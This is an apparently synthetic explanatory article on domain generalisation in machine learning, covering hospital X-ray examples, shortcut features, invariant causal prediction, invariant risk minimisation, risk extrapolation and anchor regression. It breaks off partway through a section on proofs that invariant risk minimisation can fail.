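# Domain generalisation: training on several source domains to perform well on one never seen

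## Learning from several domains to predict in one never seen

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source it was not trained on. Each source is called a *domain*. Researchers have treated hospitals, individual patients, image styles and writers of product reviews as domains. The domains used for training are the source domains, and the unseen domain on which the model must perform well is the target domain.

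An engineer trains a pneumonia classifier on labelled chest X-rays from three hospitals, A, B and C, and a fourth hospital, D, installs it. D contributed no X-rays or diagnoses, its scanners are a different make, and its patients are older. The usual theory of machine learning doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work well at D, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Medical researchers know the resulting failure well, and *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) gives its nickname, the Harvard-Stanford problem, in which a predictor trained at Harvard can do worse on Stanford's patients than Stanford's own predictor does, and vice versa. The paper focuses on rural clinics, which have too little data to train their own predictor.

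### The objective

Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution over inputs x (the X-rays) and labels y (pneumonia or not). Wang, Lan and colleagues, in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey of the field, define the task as follows. The learner receives labelled samples from m source domains P₁, …, Pₘ, no two of them alike. It must produce a predictor h with the smallest possible expected loss on a target domain Q that differs from all of them:

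minimise over h: E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Here ℓ is a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The learner has no examples from Q, so it can neither compute nor estimate this quantity. Some assumption has to connect Q to the sources. Dwork and colleagues give the simplest case without one: if all the observed populations are identical and the new one is markedly different, observing more populations teaches the learner nothing about the new one. They therefore ask only that the model do about as well at D as the worst of the predictors that the source data have not ruled out. This guarantee is useful only when the sources are informative.

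A common alternative is to treat hospitals as random draws from a population and aim for low average error on a new draw. But the average can be low even when error at one hospital is high. A model with 2% error at nine hospitals and 42% at a tenth averages 6%. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note more generally that low average error can differ substantially from low error on every domain at once.

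Domain generalisation is harder than two related problems because the engineer gets no X-rays from D during training. In domain adaptation, D supplies unlabelled X-rays before training ends, and the engineer fits the model to them. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, object that someone must repeat this work for every new domain, which takes time that a diagnostic laboratory may not have. In ordinary transfer learning, D supplies some labelled X-rays as well, and the engineer uses them to fine-tune the model.

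### How domains differ

*The inputs change.* Suppose that at every hospital the classifier errs on 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older patients. If 80% of A's patients are under 60, the classifier's error there is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. At D, where only 30% are under 60, it is 12%. X-rays relate to disease in the same way at both hospitals, but D has a larger share of older patients. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Muandet and colleagues explain that it does harm when the model cannot capture the true relation exactly, because its approximation then depends on which inputs were common in training.

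*The label frequencies change.* Suppose that at every site a certain shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. Where 34% of X-rays show pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has the disease with probability 0.306 / (0.306 + 0.066), or 82%. Where the rate is 1%, the probability is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8%. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls prevalence the most obvious difference between sites, and an easy one to accommodate in simple linear models. But that correction requires D's disease rate, which the engineer may not have. The same paper adds that the real variation is in the prevalence of a disease's causes, and that different causes may leave different traces.

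*The relation between input and label changes.* Suppose a fifth of X-rays are borderline. A's radiologists label 80% of the borderline ones as pneumonia, and D's radiologists label 20%. A classifier that labels every borderline image as pneumonia agrees with 80% of those labels at A and 20% at D, so its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 60, or 12, points lower at D. No one could predict this drop from the images alone. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study real data in which four or five people rate the sentiment of the same sentence and disagree about 40% of the time, and they treat each rater as a domain.

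Real hospitals tend to differ in several ways at once. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish shifts in population, prevalence, acquisition (scanners and protocols), annotation (labelling habits) and manifestation (how the disease shows itself). *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* goes through that list as a case study. In its test data, 36 of 78 cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection, from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's. All the models in the study performed worse outside their home institution, and with so many differences at once it is hard to say which one caused the decline.

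### Pooled training and shortcuts

The plainest way to train is to ignore the hospitals. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the labelled data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. In the version that Zhu and colleagues write out, each domain counts equally:

minimise over h: (1/m) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓ(h(xᵢⱼ), yᵢⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of examples from domain i. Merging the files without the inner division would weight the largest hospital most. Either way, ERM aims at the best predictor for the average source domain.

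Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of shift. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a single classifier is best in every domain, information about the domain cannot lower the best attainable error. If the best classifier varies between domains, pooling raises the best attainable error rate by at least γε/2, where γ is the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely labels, and ε is the probability that the best classifiers for two randomly drawn domain descriptions disagree on an input. On the sentiment data, pooled training reached 49.1% accuracy, while a model that also received each rater's profile (age, region of upbringing and so on) reached 90.5%. Another method with access to the profiles reached only 54.2%, so much of the gain depends on how a model uses them. A profile is also information about the target domain, which the engineer in the hospital example does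 not have.

ERM will use any pattern that lowers the average loss, including patterns that are accidents of the source domains. Such a feature, called a *shortcut* (or spurious feature), predicts the label in some domains, but its relation to the label weakens or reverses in others. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in a setting very close to the running example. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH together and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two source systems and 0.815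 at Indiana.

The model was probably using the hospital system as a shortcut. Ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test set, and a separate network could identify the system from more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only the pneumonia rates at the two source systems, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well at Indiana as at the source systems. When one system's rate was roughly ten times the other's, performance improved at the source systems but not at Indiana.

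The size of the drop is hard to interpret, however, because the pooled model's score of 0.815 at Indiana is no worse than its scores within a single training hospital, which were 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. It also scored higher at Indiana than the models trained only on NIH (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai (0.756), although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap. The shortcut made the pooled model's combined score at the training hospitals misleading, but it is less clear that it made the model a poor choice for Indiana.

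### The leave-one-domain-out test

Researchers can't test on a hospital that hasn't yet bought the software, so they hold out one whose data they already have. With labelled data from four domains, they train on three and test on the fourth, repeat until each domain has been held out once, and average the four results. The standard example is PACS, which contains images of seven kinds of thing, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran this test with carefully tuned ERM. Accuracy on the held-out domain was 97.8% for photographs, 88.1% for paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. The average, 85.7%, was slightly higher than that of the best specialised method they found in the literature.

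An engineer must choose a network's learning rate, when to stop training it, and other settings. If the engineer chooses them by looking at results on the hidden domain, that domain has influenced training and is no longer a fair test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers did not specify how these settings were chosen. The number of domains also limits the test, since a collection with four domains allows only four trials on a new domain, however many images each contains.

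### Origins in blood-cell data

Blanchard, Lee and Scott first stated the problem formally in 2011, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, to automate a laboratory task. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of individual blood cells, and an expert must mark the cells of the relevant type by hand for each patient before a pathologist can use the data. The measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain. The researchers asked whether a laboratory could use its archive of marked data from earlier patients to automate the marking for the next one. They trained a classifier on 10 patients, with 1,000 cells from each, and tested it on 25 others. It took as input both the cell to be classified and the whole unlabelled batch of cells from the new patient. It misclassified 2.29%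 of test cells, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data without distinguishing between patients.

By the strict definition, their method borders on domain adaptation because it uses unlabelled inputs from the target domain, though without retraining. Most later work instead predicted from x alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute the change to the field's move into computer vision, where one classifier can usually serve every domain. For example, a drawing and a photograph of a giraffe should get the same label.

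Muandet and colleagues worked on the same kind of blood data under the name "domain generalization", and their approach shaped much of the later work. Their algorithm, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), looks for a transformation of the inputs that makes the patients' distributions as similar as possible while keeping what is informative about the label. They also proved a bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new domains, which grows with the remaining dissimilarity between domains and the complexity of the transformation. In a leave-one-out test over 30 patients, a pooled classifier got 92.03% of cells right on the raw inputs and 92.72% after DICA. A classifier that also took account of the similarity between patients got 93.19% and 94.80%. The gains of 0.69 and 1.61 points are small compared with the standard deviations of roughly four to eight points.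 Muandet and colleagues assumed that the relation between a cell's properties and its type was stable or varied smoothly across patients, and they acknowledged that this would not hold in many applications.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that features shared by the source domains will work best in a new one. If an opacity in the lung predicts pneumonia equally well at A, B and C, it is probably related to the disease and will predict it at D too. A mark left by the scanner that predicts pneumonia strongly at A but weakly at C probably has to do with A. On this view, differences between source domains are useful because they reveal shortcuts like the scanner mark. Methods based on this idea include feature alignment, which trains a representation whose distribution looks the same in every source domain, and invariant risk minimisation, which tries to find a representation on which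 one classifier is optimal in all of them.

The rival expectation is that whatever predicts best in the pooled data also predicts best in the unseen domain. A shortcut that correlates positively with the label at some hospitals and negatively at others largely cancels out in the pool, and one that varies only in strength may still help at D. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that requiring invariance also loses information, such as what A and B share but C lacks, because each further domain adds a constraint and the set of features common to all domains can only shrink. The record of plain ERM also supports the rival expectation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the result of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz with turning researchers' attention to how they evaluate their methods.

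To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the opacity gives the right answer for 80% of patients at every hospital, and the scanner mark for 95% at A, 90% at B and 85% at C. If each method can use only one feature, ERM uses the mark, which is right 90% of the time on average, and a method that requires invariance uses the opacity. If the mark is right for 85% of patients at D, ERM is 5 points more accurate. If it is right for 40%, ERM is 40 points less accurate. The source data cannot show how accurate the mark will be at D. That depends on how far real target domains differ from their sources, which has to be tested by experiment.

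### When the target may already be in the model

Few models now start from scratch, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. Researchers often build their classifiers on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the web. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, warn that pretraining data on this scale may already cover many of the field's benchmarks. On PACS, Zhu and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model, leaving the model unchanged, and got an average of 98.6% on the hidden styles, about 13 points above the tuned ERM of 2020. CLIP's features may generalise better, or its pretraining data may have already included many captioned sketches and cartoons, and the accuracy figure is compatible with either explanation.

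The same doubt applies to smaller pretraining sets. The network behind the 2020 results was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and it did best when photographs were the hidden style. Before calling a domain unseen, a researcher has to know what was in the pretraining data and either search it for that domain or retrain without it. The doubt is weaker for hospital data because most records are private, but the NIH chest X-rays are public, and a model pretrained on web data may have learned from them.

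## Causal invariance and invariant risk minimisation

There is a causal argument for expecting shared features to carry over to a new hospital. Whatever directly causes a disease should keep causing it in the same way when the scanners, patients and prescribing habits change, while a feature that merely accompanies the disease may stop accompanying it. Statisticians used this argument in 2015 to build a test for causes, and machine learning researchers used it in 2019 to design a training method for neural networks.

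### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives one equation for each variable in a system. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and from random noise, which is independent of the noise in the other equations. Here is a model with three variables, in which smoking affects the risk of pneumonia and pneumonia affects whether a doctor prescribes antibiotics:

smoking ← noise

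pneumonia ← f(smoking, noise)

antibiotics ← g(pneumonia, noise)

An *intervention* replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. In this framework, each domain is the same system under a different intervention. Hospital D may serve more smokers, which changes the first equation, or have a different prescribing policy, which changes the third.

Suppose half the patients at hospitals A and D smoke, and pneumonia affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Doctors at A prescribe antibiotics to 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so 69% of patients on antibiotics have pneumonia. Doctors at D also prescribe them to 90% of patients with pneumonia, but to 60% of those without, so 27% of patients on antibiotics there have pneumonia. The risk of pneumonia among smokers is 30% at both hospitals.

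The reason is that the joint probability splits into one factor per equation:

P(smoking) × P(pneumonia | smoking) × P(antibiotics | pneumonia)

A new mix of patients changes the first factor, P(smoking), and a new prescribing policy changes the third, P(antibiotics | pneumonia). The middle factor, P(pneumonia | smoking), stays the same, and it is all you need to predict pneumonia from smoking. Predicting pneumonia from antibiotics requires Bayes' rule, which combines all three factors, so a change in any of them can make the prediction wrong.

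Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove for linear models, and extend to nonlinear ones, that if the domains differ only by interventions on variables other than the label, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. The result can fail if the model omits a direct cause. For example, if age also raises the risk and the model leaves it out, smokers will seem to be at higher risk wherever they are older. The result also fails if a hospital changes the label's own equation, as when D's radiologists call fewer borderline images pneumonia. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) states a two-way version, called modularity, that a set of variables causes Y if and only if the probability of Y given that set stays the same under every intervention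 except those on Y.

What counts as a cause is less obvious when the input is an image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) discusses this in an imagined conversation between two students. If the label is what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, the pixels cause the label. If the label is a biopsy result and the input is an X-ray, the disease came first and the pixels are an effect. The students expect the relation between pixels and label to be fairly stable already in the annotation case, so that ordinary pooled training has a good chance of succeeding. They expect invariance to help more in the biopsy case.

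### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues use the invariance of causes to find them. If the relation between a set of features and the label differs between domains, that set can't be the full set of direct causes. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, regress the label on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every source domain.
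2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the features that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The last step makes the procedure conservative. At a 5% significance level, the tests accept the true set of causes with probability at least 95%, and when they do, the intersection can contain only true causes. The procedure therefore returns a false cause at most 5% of the time, however few domains there are, though it may return no causes.

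In the pneumonia example, the procedure's result depends on how the hospitals differ. If A and D differ only in prescribing policy, the overall pneumonia rate is 20% at both, so the empty subset passes and the procedure reports no causes. Antibiotics fail the test, but the test has not shown that smoking matters. If the hospitals also differ in their share of smokers, only the subset containing smoking alone passes, and the procedure reports smoking as a cause.

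With unlimited data, adding a domain never shrinks the set of causes that the procedure identifies, and may enlarge it, as long as no domain changes the label's equation. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all the causes, as is a single extra domain that randomly disturbs all the features at once. Merging two domains gives each test more data but removes the contrast between the domains. On this theory, source diversity is therefore valuable apart from the amount of data.

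A single dataset can also be split into domains. Peters and colleagues split the records of 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college. When predicting who would get a degree, they found that 1,565 of 8,192 subsets of attributes passed the invariance test. The pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had a clear effect whichever of these 1,565 subsets was used. A split like this is safe only if the splitting variable is not an effect of the label. Dividing patients by whether they received antibiotics, for example, would create differences in the relation that is supposed to be stable.

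Peters and colleagues also tried the method on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 normal samples as one domain and strains with a single gene deleted as the other. It predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against held-out deletions, and six were right. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and no competing method got more than two right among its top eight. Two errors in eight is still far more than the method's nominal error rate allows. They list nonlinear relations, unmeasured variables and side effects of the deletions among the possible reasons. The experiment tested causal claims, and gives little evidence of how accurately the chosen genes would predict in a new domain.

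The procedure does not scale to images, because the number of subsets to try doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues had to preselect ten candidate causes per gene and try subsets of at most three. Individual pixels are also not sensible candidates for causes.

### The minimax result

Knowing the causes is useful for prediction only if a predictor built on them does well in the target domain. The main theoretical result in its favour concerns the worst case. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider every target domain Q in which the label depends on some invariant set of features exactly as it does in the sources, while everything else may change. They look for the predictor with the smallest maximum error:

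minimise over f: max over Q of E[(Y − f(X))²], with (X, Y) drawn from Q

Predicting the average of Y given the invariant features, and ignoring the other features, minimises the worst-case error across the allowed domains. To show this in the linear case, suppose Y is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise of variance V. A predictor that uses those weights has error V in every allowed domain. In one allowed domain, the other features are random numbers unrelated to Y, and no predictor can have an error below V there. So no predictor can have a worst-case error below V.

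Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state the same result in terms of interventions. The causal coefficients are best when the target domain may result from any intervention on the features, however strong. On the training distribution, they usually do worse than ordinary least squares, sometimes by a lot. If an engineer expects hospital D to differ only somewhat from A, B and C, using the causal coefficients may sacrifice accuracy to protect against shifts that don't occur.

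Rojas-Carulla and colleagues add a feature caused by the label, Z = γY + noise, and let γ vary at random between domains. If the mean of γ is zero, pooled regression has a higher expected error in a new domain than regression on the invariant features. If the mean is not zero, regression on the invariant features has the lower expected error only if γ varies enough.

All of this assumes that the invariance holds in the target domain, which, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say plainly, source data cannot confirm.

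Later work narrowed the result. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), which covers nonlinear relations, proves that the causal function is a minimax solution if the interventions keep the features within the range seen in training and at least one of them removes the influence of hidden common causes. Outside that range, the result requires further assumptions. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that, depending on the causal graph, a subset of the stable features can have better worst-case performance than the full set.

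### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

X₁ ← noise with variance s

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Domains differ in s. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients and mean squared errors:

| Features used | Coefficient on X₁ | Coefficient on X₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
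| X₁ only | 1 | – | s |
| X₂ only | – | s/(s + ½) | s/(s + ½) |
| Both | 1/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) | s/(s + 1) |

Only the coefficient in the first row is the same in every domain. The last row comes from the difference X₂ − X₁, which equals the noise in Y plus the noise in X₂. The noise in Y accounts for a share s/(s + 1) of the difference's variance, so the regression predicts Y by adding that share of the difference to X₁.

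At s = 1 the best predictor is 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂. Its error is 0.5, half that of X₁ alone. If the target domain reverses the sign of X₂, so that X₂ = −Y + noise, the error rises to 3.5, while X₁ alone still has an error of 1. If a fault fixes X₂ at a million, the error is about 250 billion. The minimax result guards against targets like these. But if X₂ only gets noisier, with noise variance v instead of 1, the mixed predictor's error is 0.25 + 0.25v, which is lower than that of X₁ alone whenever v is below 3. An engineer who discarded X₂ as unstable would lose accuracy in every such target domain.

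With two source domains of equal size, one with s = 10 and the other with s = 20, pooled regression puts a weight of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. Its errors are 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁ alone, so relying on the effect, X₂, greatly reduces error in both source domains. In a target domain with s = 0.1, however, the pooled predictor has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for X₁ alone. X₁ alone is the better predictor when s is below about 0.9.

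Other familiar methods do no better at finding X₁. Minimising the error in the worst source domain puts even more weight on X₂, about 0.95. Feature alignment would discard X₁, because the variance of X₁ doubles from one source to the other.

Invariant causal prediction fails too, because s also controls the noise in Y. The test requires errors to have the same distribution in every domain, but the causal predictor's errors have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. With unlimited data, the procedure rejects every subset and reports no causes, which is harmless. With about a hundred examples per domain, the outcome is probably worse. A test on that many examples can easily distinguish a variance of 10 from one of 20, but not 0.95 from 0.98, the error variances when X₂ is the only feature. The procedure would therefore tend to reject X₁ alone, accept both subsets that contain X₂, and report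 the effect as the cause.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The causal predictor in the example does have something constant about it. Its errors vary in size between domains, but its coefficient doesn't. Arjovsky and colleagues build their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), on this weaker kind of invariance. They split the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the expected loss in source domain e, the problem is:

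minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w is a best possible classifier on top of Φ in every source domain

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the constraint requires examples with the same features Φ(x) to have the same average label in every domain. A representation that keeps the scanner mark violates this constraint if the mark goes with pneumonia more often at A than at C. Unlike invariant causal prediction, which selects from given features, the method learns its own, so it can in principle start from pixels.

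The problem has two levels because checking the constraint for each candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in each domain. This is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplify the problem in stages.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty, λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each domain. The obvious measure is the distance between w and the domain's own best classifier, but this makes training fail in the worked example. Take the features (X₁, c·X₂) and the classifier (1, 0), which ignores X₂. Training should lead to c = 0. When c is tiny but not zero, least squares compensates by giving the second feature a huge weight, about 91 for c = 0.01 and s = 10. The penalty therefore grows sharply as c approaches 0 and drops to zero only at c = 0, so gradient descent cannot reach that solution.

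A better measure is how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

In the example this equals c²s², which falls smoothly to zero along with c. However, the penalty can also be reduced without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving Φ and doubling w cuts it to a quarter but leaves every prediction unchanged, and repeating this brings it arbitrarily close to zero.

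To close the loophole they fix w. This loses nothing in principle, since any invertible change to the classifier can move into the representation instead. More surprisingly, they show that w can be the single number 1. For linear predictors with coefficients v, they prove that a representation and a shared optimal classifier exist exactly when v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every domain. The left-hand side is the derivative of the loss with respect to a number that multiplies the whole output. So Φ becomes the entire predictor, and w = 1 is a dummy that exists only so that one can differentiate with respect to it. The resulting objective is IRMv1:

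minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The penalty is positive if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in any domain. For the pooled predictor in the example, the derivative of the loss with respect to this scale is +0.59 at s = 10 and −0.59 at s = 20, so the predictions are too large in the first domain and too small in the second. The derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this predictor, but the penalty adds their squares. Only two linear predictors have zero penalty in both domains: X₁ with coefficient 1, and the one that always outputs zero. The second has twice the error of the first, so the loss term rules it out.

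Choosing λ is harder. The pooled predictor has a total source error of 1.9, compared with 30 for X₁, and λ must exceed about 41 before the objective ranks X₁ higher. Selecting λ by accuracy on held-out source data would give a value of zero.

### The linear guarantee

A predictor that is invariant across the source domains may still not be invariant in the target. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is under these conditions:

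- The label is a linear function of some hidden causal variables plus noise. The noise has mean zero and is independent of those variables.
- The d observed features are a linear mixture of the causal variables and others, and a linear map can recover the causal ones. The other variables may be correlated with the noise in any way.
- The representation is linear and has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the features.
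- There are more than d − r + d/r source domains, and they are in "linear general position", so that none is redundant given the others.

The last condition requires the domains to be diverse, so two random halves of one hospital's records count as one domain. Arjovsky and colleagues show that truly different domains have zero probability of being redundant, so in this theory the number of domains is mainly what matters. With 100 features, a rank-1 representation needs 200 domains, a rank-10 representation 101 and a rank-50 representation 53, whereas PACS provides three source domains at a time.

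Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. Their simulations had 20 observed features, half of them causal, and they used three domains, although the formula gives more than 12 for a rank of 10. IRM still recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the task, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. In four of the eight, a hidden variable influenced both the causes and the label, which breaks the theorem's first condition. However, all eight were linear systems with 1,000 samples per domain.

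"Invariant Risk Minimization" offers no guarantee for nonlinear representations, and other researchers later proved that IRM can fail with them. The paper also points out that a model with too little capacity can miss a true cause. For example, if Y = X² and domains differ in the variance of X, the only invariant linear predictor outputs zero, although X fully determines Y. For such cases the paper suggests lowering λ and falling back on ERM.

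### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) drops the classifier and the representation and compares only the losses. Its premise is that the differences seen between source domains may reappear in the target in a more extreme form. A model with 10% error at A and 20% at B might have 30% at a hospital that lies as far beyond B as B lies from A. The method, REx, trains against such extrapolated domains. In its minimax version, with m source domains, it solves:

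minimise over h: (1 − mλ)·maxₑ Rₑ(h) + λ·Σₑ Rₑ(h), with λ ≤ 0

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training on the worst source domain. With two domains and λ = −1 it becomes twice the larger loss minus the smaller, which gives the 30% above. A simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses and proved more stable in practice:

minimise over h: Σₑ Rₑ(h) + β·Var(R₁(h), …, Rₘ(h))

Both versions can raise the loss in the best domain to bring it level with the others. The paper proves that making the losses exactly equal recovers the causal coefficients in a linear system if the domains include three different interventions on each feature. The proof uses three because the loss of a non-causal predictor is a quadratic function of the value at which the intervention fixes the feature, and a quadratic can take the same value at most twice.

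The proof assumes that the label is equally noisy in every domain, which is not true in the worked example. The causal predictor's losses there are 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear predictor with equal losses in both domains is Ŷ = X₂, with a loss of 1 in each, so a strong enough penalty makes V-REx rely entirely on the effect. The paper acknowledges that REx performs poorly when noise differs between domains and that IRM does better there.

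REx has the advantage under covariate shift, where only the input distribution changes. The raw input already satisfies IRM's constraint in this case, so IRM does not improve on ERM, while REx still pushes the model to improve on the patients for whom it performs worst. Hospitals differ in both label noise and patient mix, so neither method is the safe choice for a new hospital.

### Anchor regression

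Rothenhäusler and colleagues start from the complaint that causal coefficients are too cautious. Their method, anchor regression, lets the user choose how large a shift to prepare for. An *anchor* A is a variable that influences the system from outside and is not influenced by it, such as the identity of the hospital. The method chooses coefficients b as follows:

minimise over b: E[((I − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]

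Here P_A picks out the part of the prediction error that the anchor explains. If the anchor is the hospital, this part is each hospital's average error, and the rest is the variation around that average. γ sets how heavily the formula penalises predictions that are systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another. At γ = 1 the formula is ordinary least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, the minimised quantity equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, up to √γ times as large as the shifts in that data.

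In their example a hidden variable H affects both the feature and the label:

X ← A + H + noise

Y ← X + 2H + noise

The anchor is +1 in one source domain and −1 in the other, and all the noise variances are 1. The target domain replaces A with a shift of some other size. The equations imply these errors:

| Method | Coefficient on X | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
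| Remove domain averages, then regress (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Least squares predicts better than the causal coefficient until the shift is twice as large as in the source domains, and anchor regression with γ = 5 does so until the shift is about 3.5 times as large. The causal coefficient is therefore the best of the four only for targets well outside the range of the sources.

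The causal coefficient can also be the wrong choice for a large shift. In another of their examples, the target domain shifts the hidden variable H instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than the other three methods at every size of shift. It captures only the effect of X on Y, but the shift in H affects Y without going through X.

However, anchor regression is sensitive only to differences in averages between domains. In the earlier example with s = 10 and s = 20, every variable averages zero in both domains, so the penalty is always zero and the method gives the same answer as pooled least squares for any γ.

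### *Against All Likelihood*

Researchers still argue for invariance, now in the context of language models. In the essay *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), a co-author of the IRM paper, argues that likelihood is a poor guide to truth. A language model trained on text that often calls Berlin the capital of France will learn to repeat the claim. A careful person would check it against newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers, and drop it if only one source made it, however often. Lopez-Paz connects this with a philosophical tradition that treats facts as objective if they stay the same under changes of perspective, and presents IRM as a mathematical version of the idea.

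In the essay, Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and the little information that labels carry, since a label such as "cow" reveals little about whether the model looked at the animal or the grass. A language model's written reasoning might reveal more, so he sketches a procedure in which a model lists perspectives that could change the answer to a question, answers from each, and keeps what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. He reports no experiments with this procedure, and notes that answers from a single model are not independent sources, so they cannot expose an error present throughout its training data.

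Lopez-Paz also addresses the main objection, that a model trained on enough data would see every correlation under every condition and learn which ones hold without any special method. He replies that the world keeps producing new conditions. This is true of hospitals too, but it doesn't settle whether a penalty like IRM's would handle them better than pooled training on more varied data.

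## Proofs of when invariant risk minimisation fails

Within two years of Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear systems, other researchers proved that IRM can rely on the same shortcuts as ERM, sometimes more heavily. Many of these proofs assume unlimited data from every source domain, so the failures come from the objective, and collecting more X-rays from each hospital would not fix them.

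### Fewer domains than shortcuts

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a classification problem with two groups of features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every domain. The shortcut features also differ on average between the two classes, but by amounts that change from domain to domain. All features have Gaussian noise, and the learner sees only a mixture of them. If the mixture is linear and no domain is redundant, every useful predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the shortcuts as long as the source domains outnumber the shortcut dimensions. When they do not, the optimal predictor under IRM uses the shortcuts.

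A small example has two domains, hospitals A and B, and three shortcut dimensions, which are scanner features. Half the patients have pneumonia. One invariant feature averages +1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for the others. The scanner features average (2, 2, −1) for patients with pneumonia at hospital A and (0, 0, 3) for those at hospital B, with the signs reversed for patients without pneumonia. All four features have independent noise of variance 1.

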